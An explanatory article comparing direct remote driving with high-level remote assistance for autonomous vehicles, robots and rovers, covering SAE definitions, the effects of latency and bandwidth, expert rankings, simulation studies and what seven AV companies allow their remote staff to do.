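# High-level rescue versus direct control in the remote supervision of autonomous agents

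## What a remote supervisor can do

A remote supervisor is a person who helps an autonomous agent from a distance. The agent is a machine or program that does most of its work alone and makes its own decisions, such as a driverless taxi, a warehouse robot, a spacecraft or a coding assistant. The supervisor helps when the agent encounters a situation it cannot handle, like a road crew's improvised detour or a command that might delete the wrong files.

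Under direct control, a remote supervisor operates the agent continuously, like a driver working from a desk. In a high-level rescue, the supervisor sends an approval, a veto, an answer or a rough instruction, and the agent carries it out itself. Direct control gives the supervisor more say over every movement, but it needs a network that carries images and commands with little delay, and it occupies one person's full attention for each machine. There is a range of intermediate forms between the two, which the road-vehicle industry has gone furthest in naming and classifying.

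### The driving task and the two kinds of remote help

The industry takes most of its definitions from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. Its central concept is the driving task (in full, the "dynamic driving task"), which is everything someone must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others. It excludes choosing the destination or departure time. The technically equivalent international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision, so the wording may change.

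J3016 grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 by how driving is divided between the person and the vehicle. At Level 3 the vehicle performs the whole driving task, but a person must be ready to take over when the vehicle signals. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over, as long as the vehicle stays within the conditions its makers designed it for. Level 5 has no such restriction. Driverless taxis are Level 4.

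A Level 4 vehicle does not need a standby driver because it can stop safely by itself. SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that a person or the vehicle itself can bring about to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 must be able to reach this state by themselves. Some will pull onto the shoulder or return to a depot. Others will stop in their lane, which also meets the definition, even though a stationary car in live traffic is still a risk. If the car can stop by itself, the remote supervisor does not have to react within a second to prevent a crash and is there mainly to get it moving again.

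SAE International distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance by who performs the driving task. In remote driving, a distant person performs part or all of it in real time and has the authority to overrule the automation. In remote assistance, the vehicle performs the whole driving task throughout, and a distant person gives it information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote assistance is the vehicle industry's name for high-level rescue. In one of the standard's examples, a car cannot get past unannounced road construction, and a person supplies a new path around it. In another, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a person sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The British standards body, BSI (2023), adapted the definition of remote assistance and also excluded any immediate safety-critical intervention,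 such as a last-second stop.

### One row of cones, eight kinds of help

A driverless car may come to traffic cones in an unusual pattern and be unable to determine whether they close its lane or only shift it sideways. Waymo's *Fleet response*, the robotaxi company's description of its remote help, gives oddly placed cones at a construction site as a typical reason for a car to request guidance from a person.

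*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, sorts the published proposals for helping such a car into six types, from direct control to correcting what the car perceives. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) also covers authorizing a maneuver and only watching. The table lists the forms of help roughly in order of how much the person does, from most to least.

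| Form of help | What the supervisor sends | How often | Who keeps the car from hitting things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | Continuously | The supervisor |
| Shared control | The same commands | Continuously | The supervisor, with a controller in the car that can override |
| Trajectory guidance | A path with a speed for each part of it | Every few meters, or more often | The supervisor |
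| Waypoint guidance | A few points on a map or camera image | Once or a few times per obstruction | The car |
| Choosing a plan | A pick from the car's own candidate paths | Once per decision | The car |
| Correcting perception | A mark that means "obstacle" or "free space" | Once per misread object | The car, using the corrected picture |
| Approving or vetoing | Yes or no to a proposed maneuver | Once per proposal | The car |
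| Only watching | Nothing, or at most an emergency stop | Rarely or never | The car |

Under direct control, the car streams its camera and sensor data to a desk with a steering wheel and pedals, and the supervisor drives around the cones. This works even if the car's software can't interpret the scene at all. But it depends entirely on a person who sees the street only through screens, over a mobile network that may lag or fail.

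In shared control, the supervisor drives the car remotely while a controller in the car compares each command with a list of obstacles or a map of free space, and overrides any command that would end in a collision or take the car off the road. If the supervisor steers too close to a cone, the car steers away from it. These corrections can confuse the supervisor, and *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) lists the effort of understanding them as one drawback of shared control.

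With trajectory guidance, the supervisor specifies a path past the cones, including speeds, and the car stabilizes itself as it follows the path. In one early version, the supervisor sent the path in segments several meters long, and the car stopped at the end of a segment unless the next had arrived. A late signal then makes the car pause, whereas under direct control it might make the car swerve. But the supervisor takes over both perception and planning from the car. If the supervisor misses a worker standing behind the cones, the car will follow the path toward him unless it has a separate emergency brake.

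Waypoint guidance moves that responsibility to the car. The supervisor clicks a few points that lead past the cones, software joins them into a path, and the car plans its own motion along it, departing from the points where its surroundings require it. The car should now detect the worker behind the cones as an obstacle. The drawback, according to Majstorović and colleagues, is often slow, stop-and-go progress.

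The car can also draw the paths and let the supervisor choose one. In the published method, which some papers call interactive path planning and others call collaborative planning, software generates many feasible paths, groups similar ones, and displays the best of each group. At the cones, the supervisor might see one path that stays in the lane and another that moves over, and click on one of them. This is quick, provided that one of the displayed paths is good.

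When the car can plan well enough but has misread the scene, the supervisor can correct its perception. The supervisor draws a polygon around the doubtful area and labels it as an obstacle or as free space, and the car then replans without further help. At the cones, the supervisor could mark the closed lane as blocked or tell the car to ignore a single fallen cone. In Californian reports for December 2020 to November 2021, object detection accounted for 708 of 2,629 disengagements (moments when the automation switched off), more than any other cause in the analysis that Brecht and colleagues used. The car still avoids collisions, but it relies on the supervisor's edit to do so, and if a polygon wrongly marks an occupied patch of road as free, the car loses that protection there.

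Approving a maneuver requires still less of the supervisor. The car proposes to cross into the neighboring lane and go around the cones, and the person says yes or no. Bogdoll and colleagues cite the self-driving company Argo AI, whose remote staff could authorize maneuvers the car recommended but gave no other input. They also cite the German law of 2021, under which a "technical supervisor" may authorize the car's proposals, suggest alternatives or deactivate the vehicle. If the supervisor refuses and the car has no second proposal, it stays where it is. A person who only watches cannot help the car past the cones.

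Working services mix these forms. Waymo says a supervisor can indicate which lane is closed by cones, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a whole path. The supervisor can see live camera feeds and a three-dimensional view of what the car perceives, and can rewind the feeds to see how the situation arose. Waymo says the car weighs the supervisor's answer against its other information, stays in control throughout, and may still stop if that seems safest. This account describes the system's design and does not include figures on how often a car does not follow an answer.

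Further down the table, the person does less and more of the car's own systems have to work. Waypoints are of little use to a car that cannot detect obstacles, but a supervisor can still guide it by trajectory. A lighter form of help therefore suits a car whose remaining systems work, and is not better in every case.

### Disputed borders

Shared control counts as remote driving because the person performs part of the driving task in real time. Trajectory guidance is harder to classify. Majstorović and colleagues call it remote driving, while *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of remote interfaces for road works, counts its own version as remote assistance and describes the transition between the categories as fluid.

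Recognizing objects is part of the driving task, so Bogdoll and colleagues note that, on a strict reading of J3016, a remote assistant cannot classify an object for the car. In the standard's own example of the empty bag, the assistant identifies the object but sends the car only the instruction to proceed. The distinction is thin, and Bogdoll and colleagues group this kind of classification with remote assistance anyway.

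Taxonomies differ even on whether a person who monitors can stop the vehicle. In the taxonomy of Bogdoll and colleagues, that person cannot intervene at all. In that of Majstorović and colleagues, the person can trigger emergency braking or a stop in a minimal risk condition. Readers can therefore learn little from the term *remote assistance* on a company's website. It is more informative to ask who would notice the worker behind the cones under each form of help.

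### Watching and being on call

Some supervisors watch the agent continuously, while others attend to it only when it sends a help request, a message asking for a decision or information. SAE International's standard J3016 similarly distinguishes monitoring from being receptive. For example, a person can hear a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. Remote assistance in J3016 is event-driven, so the assistant can be on call. At Level 3, the standard also provides for a remote standby person, who need not monitor the driving but must respond promptly to a request and becomes a remote driver on taking over.

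Some frameworks count watching as a kind of remote operation, alongside remote driving and remote assistance. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) instead treats it as an enabling activity that may happen before or during either, because watching alone does not affect the vehicle's motion.

The difference matters considerably for safety because an on-call supervisor learns only of trouble that the agent has detected. If the car wrongly classifies its lane as open despite the cones, it sends no help request, and the supervisor never sees the cones. A supervisor who watches continuously has some chance of catching the mistake, but has less attention for other cars.

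### Supervisory control

The idea of remotely supervising a partly autonomous machine is older than the driverless car. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and the arms and sensors on them. At the time, divers were reaching their limits, computers were becoming small and cheap, and nobody could build a robot that would do one-of-a-kind seabed jobs on its own. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a machine with its own sensors and computer decides and acts for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes the controls.

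An experimental manipulator arm at MIT from the same period worked this way. Its operator could move the arm with hand controls or write a short program for taking a nut off a bolt: grip, turn half a revolution, pull, and turn again if the force showed that the nut still held. One button ran the program. Pulling on the control stick returned control to the operator, and a stop button halted the arm.

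Sheridan and Verplank also set out a ten-level scale of automation, which runs from the person doing the work to the computer deciding everything, including whether to inform the person. Levels 5 and 6 are directly relevant to high-level rescue. At level 5 the computer carries out its chosen action only if the person approves. At level 6 it announces the action and goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. If nobody responds, a car at level 5 keeps waiting behind the cones, while a car at level 6 might drive around them after, say, ten seconds.

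Classifications of software agents draw on these distinctions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of such agents, traces the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) back through J3016 to the undersea scale. A user can help in familiar ways, by taking over the keyboard to do part of the work, redirecting the task when the agent asks for expertise or preferences, or answering an approval prompt, which is a request for permission to take one particular action. At the most autonomous level, the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. For the level built on approvals, Feng and colleagues list as an open question how to keep users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals.

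## How delay and bandwidth limit direct control

A supervisor driving a car remotely sees the road as it was a moment ago, and each steering command reaches the car a moment after it is sent. These two lags add up to the round-trip delay, which is the time a signal takes to travel from the car to the supervisor and back, excluding the supervisor's thinking time.

At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 meters every second. With a round-trip delay of 0.5 seconds, it travels 6.7 meters between the moment its camera records a pedestrian stepping off the curb and the earliest moment a brake command could arrive, even if the supervisor reacts instantly. A supervisor who takes a second to notice the pedestrian and press the pedal adds another 13.4 meters, as would a driver in the car.

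Half a second is a realistic round-trip delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's US support centers and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. Doubling these figures gives round trips of 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 4.0 and 6.7 meters. Waymo's staff advise the cars rather than drive them, so these distances show only what a remote driver would face over the same connections.

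Doubling the one-way delay is also only an approximation, because video and commands rarely take equally long. In tests over a real wireless network, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports delays of about 100 milliseconds from the supervisor to the vehicle and 300 milliseconds in the other direction. The round trip took about 400 milliseconds, whereas doubling either figure would have given 200 or 600. Half of all messages also take longer than the median, some perhaps much longer.

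### Why a delayed steering loop starts to weave

Suppose the car drifts toward the right side of its lane. The supervisor sees the drift late and steers left. The picture does not change at first, so the supervisor steers further left. By the time the screen shows the car back in the middle of the lane, the real car has already passed it and is still turning left. The supervisor now steers right, again too late and too hard. If each swing is larger than the last, the car soon leaves the lane.

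Control theory gives a limit for a simple version of this loop, in which the supervisor steers in proportion to the error and the error shrinks at a rate proportional to the steering. In such a loop the car's position trails the steering by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, however fast the car weaves. The delay adds a further lag, equal to the frequency of the weave (in radians per second) multiplied by the delay (in seconds), so a delay that hardly matters in a slow weave takes up a large part of a fast one. Once the two lags add up to half a cycle, or π radians, each correction feeds the swing it should cancel. Engineers keep a reserve below that point, which they call the phase margin. This leaves:

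crossover frequency = (π/2 − phase margin) / total delay

The crossover frequency is roughly the fastest weave the supervisor can still correct. The total delay in the formula includes the supervisor's reaction time, the car's steering lag, and the network delay.

Suppose the phase margin is 45 degrees (π/4) and the person and the steering together add 0.25 seconds of delay. Without any network delay, the crossover frequency is about 3.1 radians per second, or one full weave from side to side every 2 seconds. A round-trip network delay of 0.5 seconds raises the total to 0.75 seconds and lowers the crossover frequency to about 1.05 radians per second, or one weave every 6 seconds. At 30 mph, the car covers 27 meters in 2 seconds and 80 meters in 6. A person in the car can therefore correct a disturbance that plays out over 27 meters of road, such as a gust of wind, while a remote supervisor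 can correct only those that stretch over about 80 meters. If the supervisor made sharper corrections, the car would start to weave. The remedy is to steer gently and drive slowly, since at 10 mph the car covers only 27 meters in 6 seconds.

The formula is a simplification. Drivers can see a bend coming and begin to turn before they reach it, so the limit applies to errors they could not foresee. Even so, *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* similarly treats delay as a cap on how fast the control loop can respond, and checks this with an experiment in which a person tracks a moving target.

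Khalil and Kwon (2026) tested this more directly in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*. In 180 simulated drives at a target speed of 30 km/h, software on a remote computer kept the car in its lane using only the delayed camera images. Each row of the table covers 30 drives. The delays are medians in milliseconds, and the totals are simple sums.

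| Video delay | Command delay | Total | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | about 9 | 71 | 30 |
| 136 | about 9 | 145 | 28 |
| 211 | about 9 | 220 | 15 |
| 287 | about 9 | 296 | 11 |
| 211 | 83 | 294 | 9 |
| 287 | 108 | 395 | 3 |

Performance declined unevenly as delay increased. The software handled 145 milliseconds but failed on half of its drives at 220, overshooting and counter-steering as the theory predicts. Two conditions with nearly the same total delay, divided differently between video and commands, produced similar results (11 and 9 drives completed). This fits the formula, in which only the total matters. But Khalil and Kwon deliberately kept the controller's settings fixed. A controller tuned for longer delays, or a person who slowed down, might have tolerated more delay.

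### How much delay people tolerate

People seem to cope with short delays. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) had 29 students drive through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and overtaking. They found no significant difference in driving times, hard braking or mental workload between delays of 50 and 150 milliseconds. No drives ended in a crash at 50 milliseconds and three did at 150, too few to tell whether the delay caused them. An earlier highway study by Musicant and two other colleagues found significant deterioration only at 250 milliseconds.

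Other experiments found a similar threshold. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Musicant and colleagues cite a simulator study by Brudnak in which a 500-millisecond delay cut speed by 30 percent and increased deviation from the path by 148 percent. Waymo's US figure, when doubled, is at the upper end of the range where performance starts to decline.

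One countermeasure is a predictive display, which draws the car on the screen where it should be by now. In Brudnak's study, it brought speed back to about 90 percent of normal, but the deviation was still some 60 percent higher than without delay. In the study by Musicant and colleagues, students driving with a delay of 150 milliseconds gained nothing from such a display, probably because the delay had hardly worsened their driving. A display can extrapolate movements that have already begun, but it cannot show a pedestrian who has stepped into the road since the camera took the last picture.

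Variable delays are worse than long but constant ones. According to earlier work cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), remote driving tolerates small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. With a constant delay, a driver can learn to turn the wheel a fixed moment early. If the delay jumps between 100 and 400 milliseconds, the driver can't learn one fixed correction. Engineers can even out the variation by buffering the early video frames, but then nearly every frame appears as late as the slow ones.

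A faster network does not remove all of the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a trial over a 5G mobile network in which the vehicle took up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command, with much of that delay caused by the steering system itself. The researchers considered their setup safe only below 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, a car moves 4.2 meters in 750 milliseconds.

### Moving and waiting

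With delays of a second or more, operators stop steering continuously and use a different technique. Ferrell (1965) studied it in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, using a simple mechanical hand at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The hand could move in two directions and grasp, and Ferrell added a delay between the operator's controls and the hand. In related experiments by Ferrell and Sheridan, people had to pick up a small block with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds.

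Most operators hit on the same strategy without instruction. They made one movement without feedback, stopped, waited until they could see the result, and then made the next. This "move-and-wait" strategy avoids the weaving described above, because the operator never corrects an error before seeing the effect of the previous correction. It costs time, but Ferrell could predict how much from trials without any delay. Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, reproduce the formula with each movement listed separately. With the terms that do not depend on the delay gathered into one, it reads:

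T = T₀ + N(r + d) + d

Here T is the time to complete the task, T₀ is the time it takes without delay, N is the number of separate movements, r is the operator's reaction time and d is the delay. N increases with the difficulty of the task, which depends on how far the hand has to travel and how precisely it has to arrive.

An illustrative task needs six movements (N = 6) and takes 10 seconds without delay. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a delay of 0.5 seconds stretches the task to 14.7 seconds, and a delay of 3 seconds stretches it to 32.2. If the machine could make all six movements by itself after a single instruction, at the same pace, N would fall to one and the task would take 16.2 seconds with the 3-second delay. Designers can't shorten the delay to the moon, but they can use high-level rescue to reduce the number of times the machine has to wait for a person.

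Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a more capable arm that copied the operator's arm and hand movements. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes, and fitted a plate over a peg. They watched through a camera, and Black used videotape to delay the picture by 3.5 seconds. The delay made the tasks take about ten times as long. Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits, and the delay affected final positioning, the most exact part of the work, more than any other part. In the plate task, a tighter hole made a clear difference with the delay but no significant difference without it.

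Operators also use move-and-wait at much shorter delays. *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* reports that many operators of a surgical robot adopted it at just 200 and 300 milliseconds. One possible reason is that even short delays disrupt people's feel for their own movements. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* cites experiments by Held and colleagues in which people essentially could not adapt their hand-eye coordination to delays as small as 0.3 seconds, though they could still work in deliberate steps.

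Moving and then waiting only works if the situation doesn't change during the wait. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, people kept their accuracy at delays beyond 1.5 seconds by pausing. When the experimenters set the pace, which ruled out pauses, errors kept growing, and some people could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed. An operator can leave a block on a table for 3 seconds, and a remote driver can pause in an empty parking lot, but one merging onto a highway can hardly do so because the other cars keep moving.

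Low speed helps less when the delay is long. In *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966), 30 people steered a vehicle along a course at 2 to 5 mph, using an early predictive display. The delay was 2.6 seconds, about the time a radio signal needs to reach the moon and return. At 5 mph, the vehicle moves 5.8 meters in that time, almost as far as the car at 30 mph moves during its half-second delay.

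### What fits through a narrow connection

Bandwidth, the amount of data that a connection can carry per second, is a separate limit from delay, and a connection can be good in one and poor in the other. Direct control needs most of its bandwidth for video. Steering commands are small, as are paths and approvals. The next table uses illustrative sizes of 4 million bits per second for a compressed video stream, 100 kilobytes for a still image, and 100 bytes for the addressing and security data in each message to the car. The last column gives the sending time at 9,600 bits per second, about the speed of an old telephone modem.

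| What crosses the connection | Size in bits | Sending time |
|---|---|---|
| One second of video | 4,000,000 | 7 minutes |
| One still image | 800,000 | 83 seconds |
| One second of steering commands (20 messages) | 16,000 | 1.7 seconds |
| A drawn path of 20 points | 2,080 | 0.2 seconds |
| A yes or no | 800 | 0.08 seconds |

At this speed direct control is impossible in both directions, since even one second of steering commands takes more than a second to send. The supervisor can easily send a path or an approval, and has to send it only once. Low bandwidth also causes delay. When a camera produces more data than the connection can carry, the surplus waits in a queue, and the picture falls steadily further behind unless the system lowers the quality or drops frames.

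DARPA, the US military's research agency, deliberately degraded communication between robots and their operators in the finals of its Robotics Challenge in June 2015. The robots had to complete eight disaster-response tasks, including driving a car, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs, while their operators sat about a quarter of a mile away. *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the firm that supplied the equipment for disrupting the network, describes two connections. A low-bandwidth connection was always open and carried commands and basic data in both directions at up to 9,600 bits per second. A high-bandwidth connection carried images and three-dimensional scans from the robot to the operators at 300 million bits per second.

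Outdoors, the high-bandwidth connection ran without interruption. Once a robot entered the mock building, the connection opened for only one second at a time, between blackouts that lasted up to 30 seconds and followed a schedule the teams did not know. The blackouts became shorter as a run went on and stopped after 45 minutes. A test message typically took 1.25 seconds to travel to the robot and back. This delay came from the organizers' limit of 1,024 bits per second on such messages, not from distance.

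The teams adapted their software to the gaps. Some compressed each complete set of images and scans enough to send three sets every second, so that at least one would get through whenever the connection opened. Others had the robot send small probe messages continuously. When one arrived, the operator's side used the narrow connection to tell the robot to start sending. This worked only if the team kept that connection nearly empty. The operators then studied a detailed but aging image and sent a short command, such as "move forward two inches."

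Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* points out that the robots handled walking, grasping and arm movements themselves, while people in the garage made all the high-level decisions. Some teams went further than the rules required. Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session* reports that MIT's team chose to have as little contact with its robot as possible.

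*Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (Crowe, 2015) reported that only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, and gave the degraded communications as one reason. IWL observed that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, and that robots struggled most when their operators depended on seeing an image before every command. This agrees with Ferrell's count of waits, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the best-funded or best-built robots may have been both more successful and more autonomous.

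### When the delay lasts minutes

The tolerable delay depends on the kind of command a person sends. The practitioners interviewed for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* accepted delays of 0 to 2 seconds for direct control. Those who dismantle nuclear plants wanted no perceptible delay. But one ocean engineer accepted 7 to 15 seconds for low-level commands and 24 hours for high-level objectives.

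Mars rovers operate with some of the longest delays. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, operators trying to stop a rover at the edge of a sand trap would see the sand 20 minutes late, and their command would take another 20 minutes to arrive. In those 40 minutes, even a rover like NASA's Perseverance, which has a top speed of only about 4 centimeters per second, could drive about 100 meters. Move-and-wait control would be safe but impractically slow, since a drive with 30 corrections would require 20 hours of waiting at 40 minutes per move.

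The operators therefore send a sequence of commands that normally covers at least one Martian day, and the rover carries it out alone. They plan its drives, photographs and arm movements from the images and measurements it has sent back, usually through a spacecraft orbiting Mars. Where the images show the ground clearly, the operators may specify the route themselves. Otherwise, they can give a destination and let the rover choose the route. The rover then photographs the terrain with pairs of cameras, builds a three-dimensional map, and steers around rocks and steep slopes. It also stops if it tilts or slips beyond the limits set for the drive.

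This is a fairly pure form of high-level rescue, since the rover itself avoids hazards that no one on Earth could respond to in time. It also has a drawback that doesn't appear in the earlier examples. If the rover halts after ten minutes because a wheel has slipped, it may sit there until the next planning session, and a misjudged instruction can waste a day.

### The supervisor still needs a picture

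High-level rescue removes the person from the fast steering loop and makes the message to the agent tiny, but it reduces the data sent to the supervisor much less. To decide whether a car may go around a row of cones, the supervisor has to see the cones, the lane beside them and whoever is working behind them. At 9,600 bits per second, the still image in the table would take 83 seconds to arrive, while the answer would take less than a tenth of a second.

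High-level rescue does relax the timing. The supervisor does not need 30 images per second and can study a single image for a while if the car is stopped somewhere safe. The vehicle also depends less on an unbroken connection, because it can stop at the end of its path if the link drops. However, this approach may be slower. In a trial with a miniature vehicle, *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024) found that seven experts took longer when they drew a path first than when they used a steering wheel.

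Even when a picture arrives, it can be misleading. The people in Black's experiment often lowered the peg in front of or behind its hole because the flat television image gave them no sense of depth. They had learned to judge the peg's position by moving it back and forth, but they could not do this with the delay. Similarly, a supervisor who looks at one still image of the cones may not be able to tell whether the gap is wide enough for the car.

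The car needs the least bandwidth if it sends a short description instead of an image, for instance that cones block its lane and the next lane is free. Almost any connection can carry this. But if the car has failed to detect the worker, the description will not mention him, and the supervisor will approve the maneuver with nothing to check the description against.

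## Direct control and high-level rescue compared

High-level rescue copes better with delay and narrow connections than direct control does, but it isn't necessarily quicker, safer or less tiring for the supervisor. Brecht and colleagues' literature search found only one study that compared direct control with a form of high-level rescue, along with four that compared it with shared control and one that compared it with trajectory guidance. In the one study of high-level rescue, Feiler's doctoral thesis (2023), correcting the car's perception put less mental load on supervisors than steering did. Feiler had helped to propose the method, so the result needs to be repeated independently.

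### Eight experts and five stuck cars

Brecht and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a workshop in which eight experts from universities and companies, most of them specialists in remote driving, judged six forms of help in five situations. For each situation, they read a description and watched a simulated car get stuck and then follow the intended way out. They then had 20 minutes to rate every form of help on five criteria: completion time, the risk created by a supervisor's mistake, robustness against network trouble, mental demand, and controllability, meaning how well the supervisor could judge the danger and act on it.

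Direct control came last on the first four criteria and first on controllability. The experts reasoned that people already know how to drive, and that someone steering can change course at any moment. Correcting the car's perception came first on completion time, network robustness and mental demand, but last on controllability. Choosing among the car's own plans carried the least risk from human error, because the supervisor does so little.

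The experts also ranked the six forms for each situation, with 1 as the best.

| Situation | Direct control | Shared control | Trajectory guidance | Waypoint guidance | Choosing a plan | Correcting perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False obstacle in a one-way street | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unmapped road works | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Badly parked car at an intersection | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
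| Double-parked car, solid center line | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Left turn across busy traffic | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

High-level rescue did best where the problem was stationary and clearly visible. For the left turn, in which the car had to use a gap between oncoming vehicles, the experts preferred steering. Half of them thought that correcting perception could not solve this case, because it was unclear what the supervisor should correct. Shared control came last for the false obstacle, presumably because the controller in the car would try to avoid an object that wasn't there.

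In a separate overall ranking, the experts put shared control first because it could help in many different situations, even though the high-level forms had done better on most of the criteria. Choosing a plan and correcting perception tied for second. Brecht and colleagues recommend building all three, with shared control for the cases that the other two cannot solve.

These rankings are predictions by experts who never operated the systems. The experts assumed that direct control had no collision avoidance, which counted against it. They also assumed that a supervisor who had picked a plan or corrected the car's perception would disconnect immediately and let the car carry on. If the supervisor has to watch until the car is past the obstruction, much of the time saved disappears. Brecht and colleagues leave open whether this monitoring is necessary.

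At least one of the experts' predictions does not match measurements. They expected direct control to be the slowest form of all, but trajectory guidance was slower in a simulation study that Brecht and colleagues cite and in the miniature-vehicle trial by Wolf and colleagues. The workshop's definition of completion time may explain part of the difference, since it included accepting the request, understanding the scene and handing the car back.

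### Guiding simulated cars through road works

*Introducing ROADS* measured performance under three kinds of guidance but did not include steering. Its 23 participants, who averaged 24 years old and had no experience of remote control, guided simulated cars through road works on a three-lane highway. They drew a path with the mouse (trajectory guidance), clicked individual points (waypoint guidance), or picked one of up to three paths the software offered.

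One to four cars requested help at the same time. Each participant worked through all 12 combinations of method and number of cars, for a total of 30 help requests, with 120 seconds per combination. A car had to travel 600 meters before it could drive on alone, and it had already planned the first 200.

| | Drawing a path | Clicking points | Choosing a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest inputs needed per car at the standard zoom | 10 | 7 | 3 |
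| Average workload, on a 20-point scale | 9.7 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Average usability, out of 100 | 58 | 65 | 82 |

Participants clearly preferred choosing a path, which also kept the cars closest to the middle of their lanes. They missed the most requests when they had to draw, and the gap between the methods grew sharply when four cars needed help at once. The paper is inconsistent about which end of its satisfaction scale means more satisfied, so its satisfaction results are hard to use.

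The experiment gave path choice a large advantage, because the software could always offer at least one good path. A real car is often stuck because its planner has found none. *Introducing ROADS* acknowledges this and suggests path choice as the default, with waypoints as the workaround. The result therefore applies to cars that can plan well and need a person mainly to choose or give permission. It can't show that path choice is better than driving remotely with a steering wheel. The researchers also deliberately left out delay, so the result can't show how well any of the methods works when the operator's picture is delayed.

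*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyzes drives by a varied group of remote drivers in real traffic, partly to check whether findings from simulators hold up. But data on remote driving alone cannot show how direct control compares with high-level rescue. That would take an experiment in which the same people free the same stuck cars by both methods, over a connection with realistic delays.

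### What seven companies allow

Companies have had to choose between direct control and high-level rescue without such an experiment. In February 2026 Ed Markey, a US senator, wrote to the major developers of autonomous vehicles about their remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox replied. The letters are the companies' own accounts of their designs, written to a critic, and none of the companies disclosed how often remote staff step in.

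Six of the seven companies rule out remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora built its driverless trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely. May Mobility, Motional and Zoox write that their staff cannot drive the vehicles. Nuro writes that its staff do not drive its vehicles directly, and Waymo writes that it has never used remote driving.

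The companies differ somewhat in what their staff may do instead. May Mobility's staff can suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's proposals to go beyond its normal permissions. Motional's staff can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area. If remote help fails, Motional may send someone to the car. Zoox's staff can assess a scene or suggest a path. All six companies write that the vehicle checks the advice and can reject it.

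According to Motional's letter, about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6 percent after the company improved the car's lane changes and other avoidance maneuvers. The Munich experts thought high-level rescue worked best for stationary obstacles in plain view. If other companies' cars also learn to handle these first, the remaining requests may include a larger share of the moving, ambiguous situations for which the experts preferred steering. Motional gives only shares, however, so the number of difficult requests may not have grown.

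Tesla is the exception. According to its letter, Tesla's supervisors can advise the car, change its path, and send single commands such as a short, slow "nudge" forward or backward. If all else fails, they may take direct control for a limited time. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and its software then limits them to 10 mph. A later passage in the letter is stricter, allowing them to take over only when the car is stopped. Tesla says it allows direct control so that a supervisor can promptly move a car that has stopped in a bad place, without waiting for emergency workers or the company's field staff.

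Waymo has a tool that comes close to direct control, meant for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained employee in the United States could prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph for a short distance, with the steering held at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

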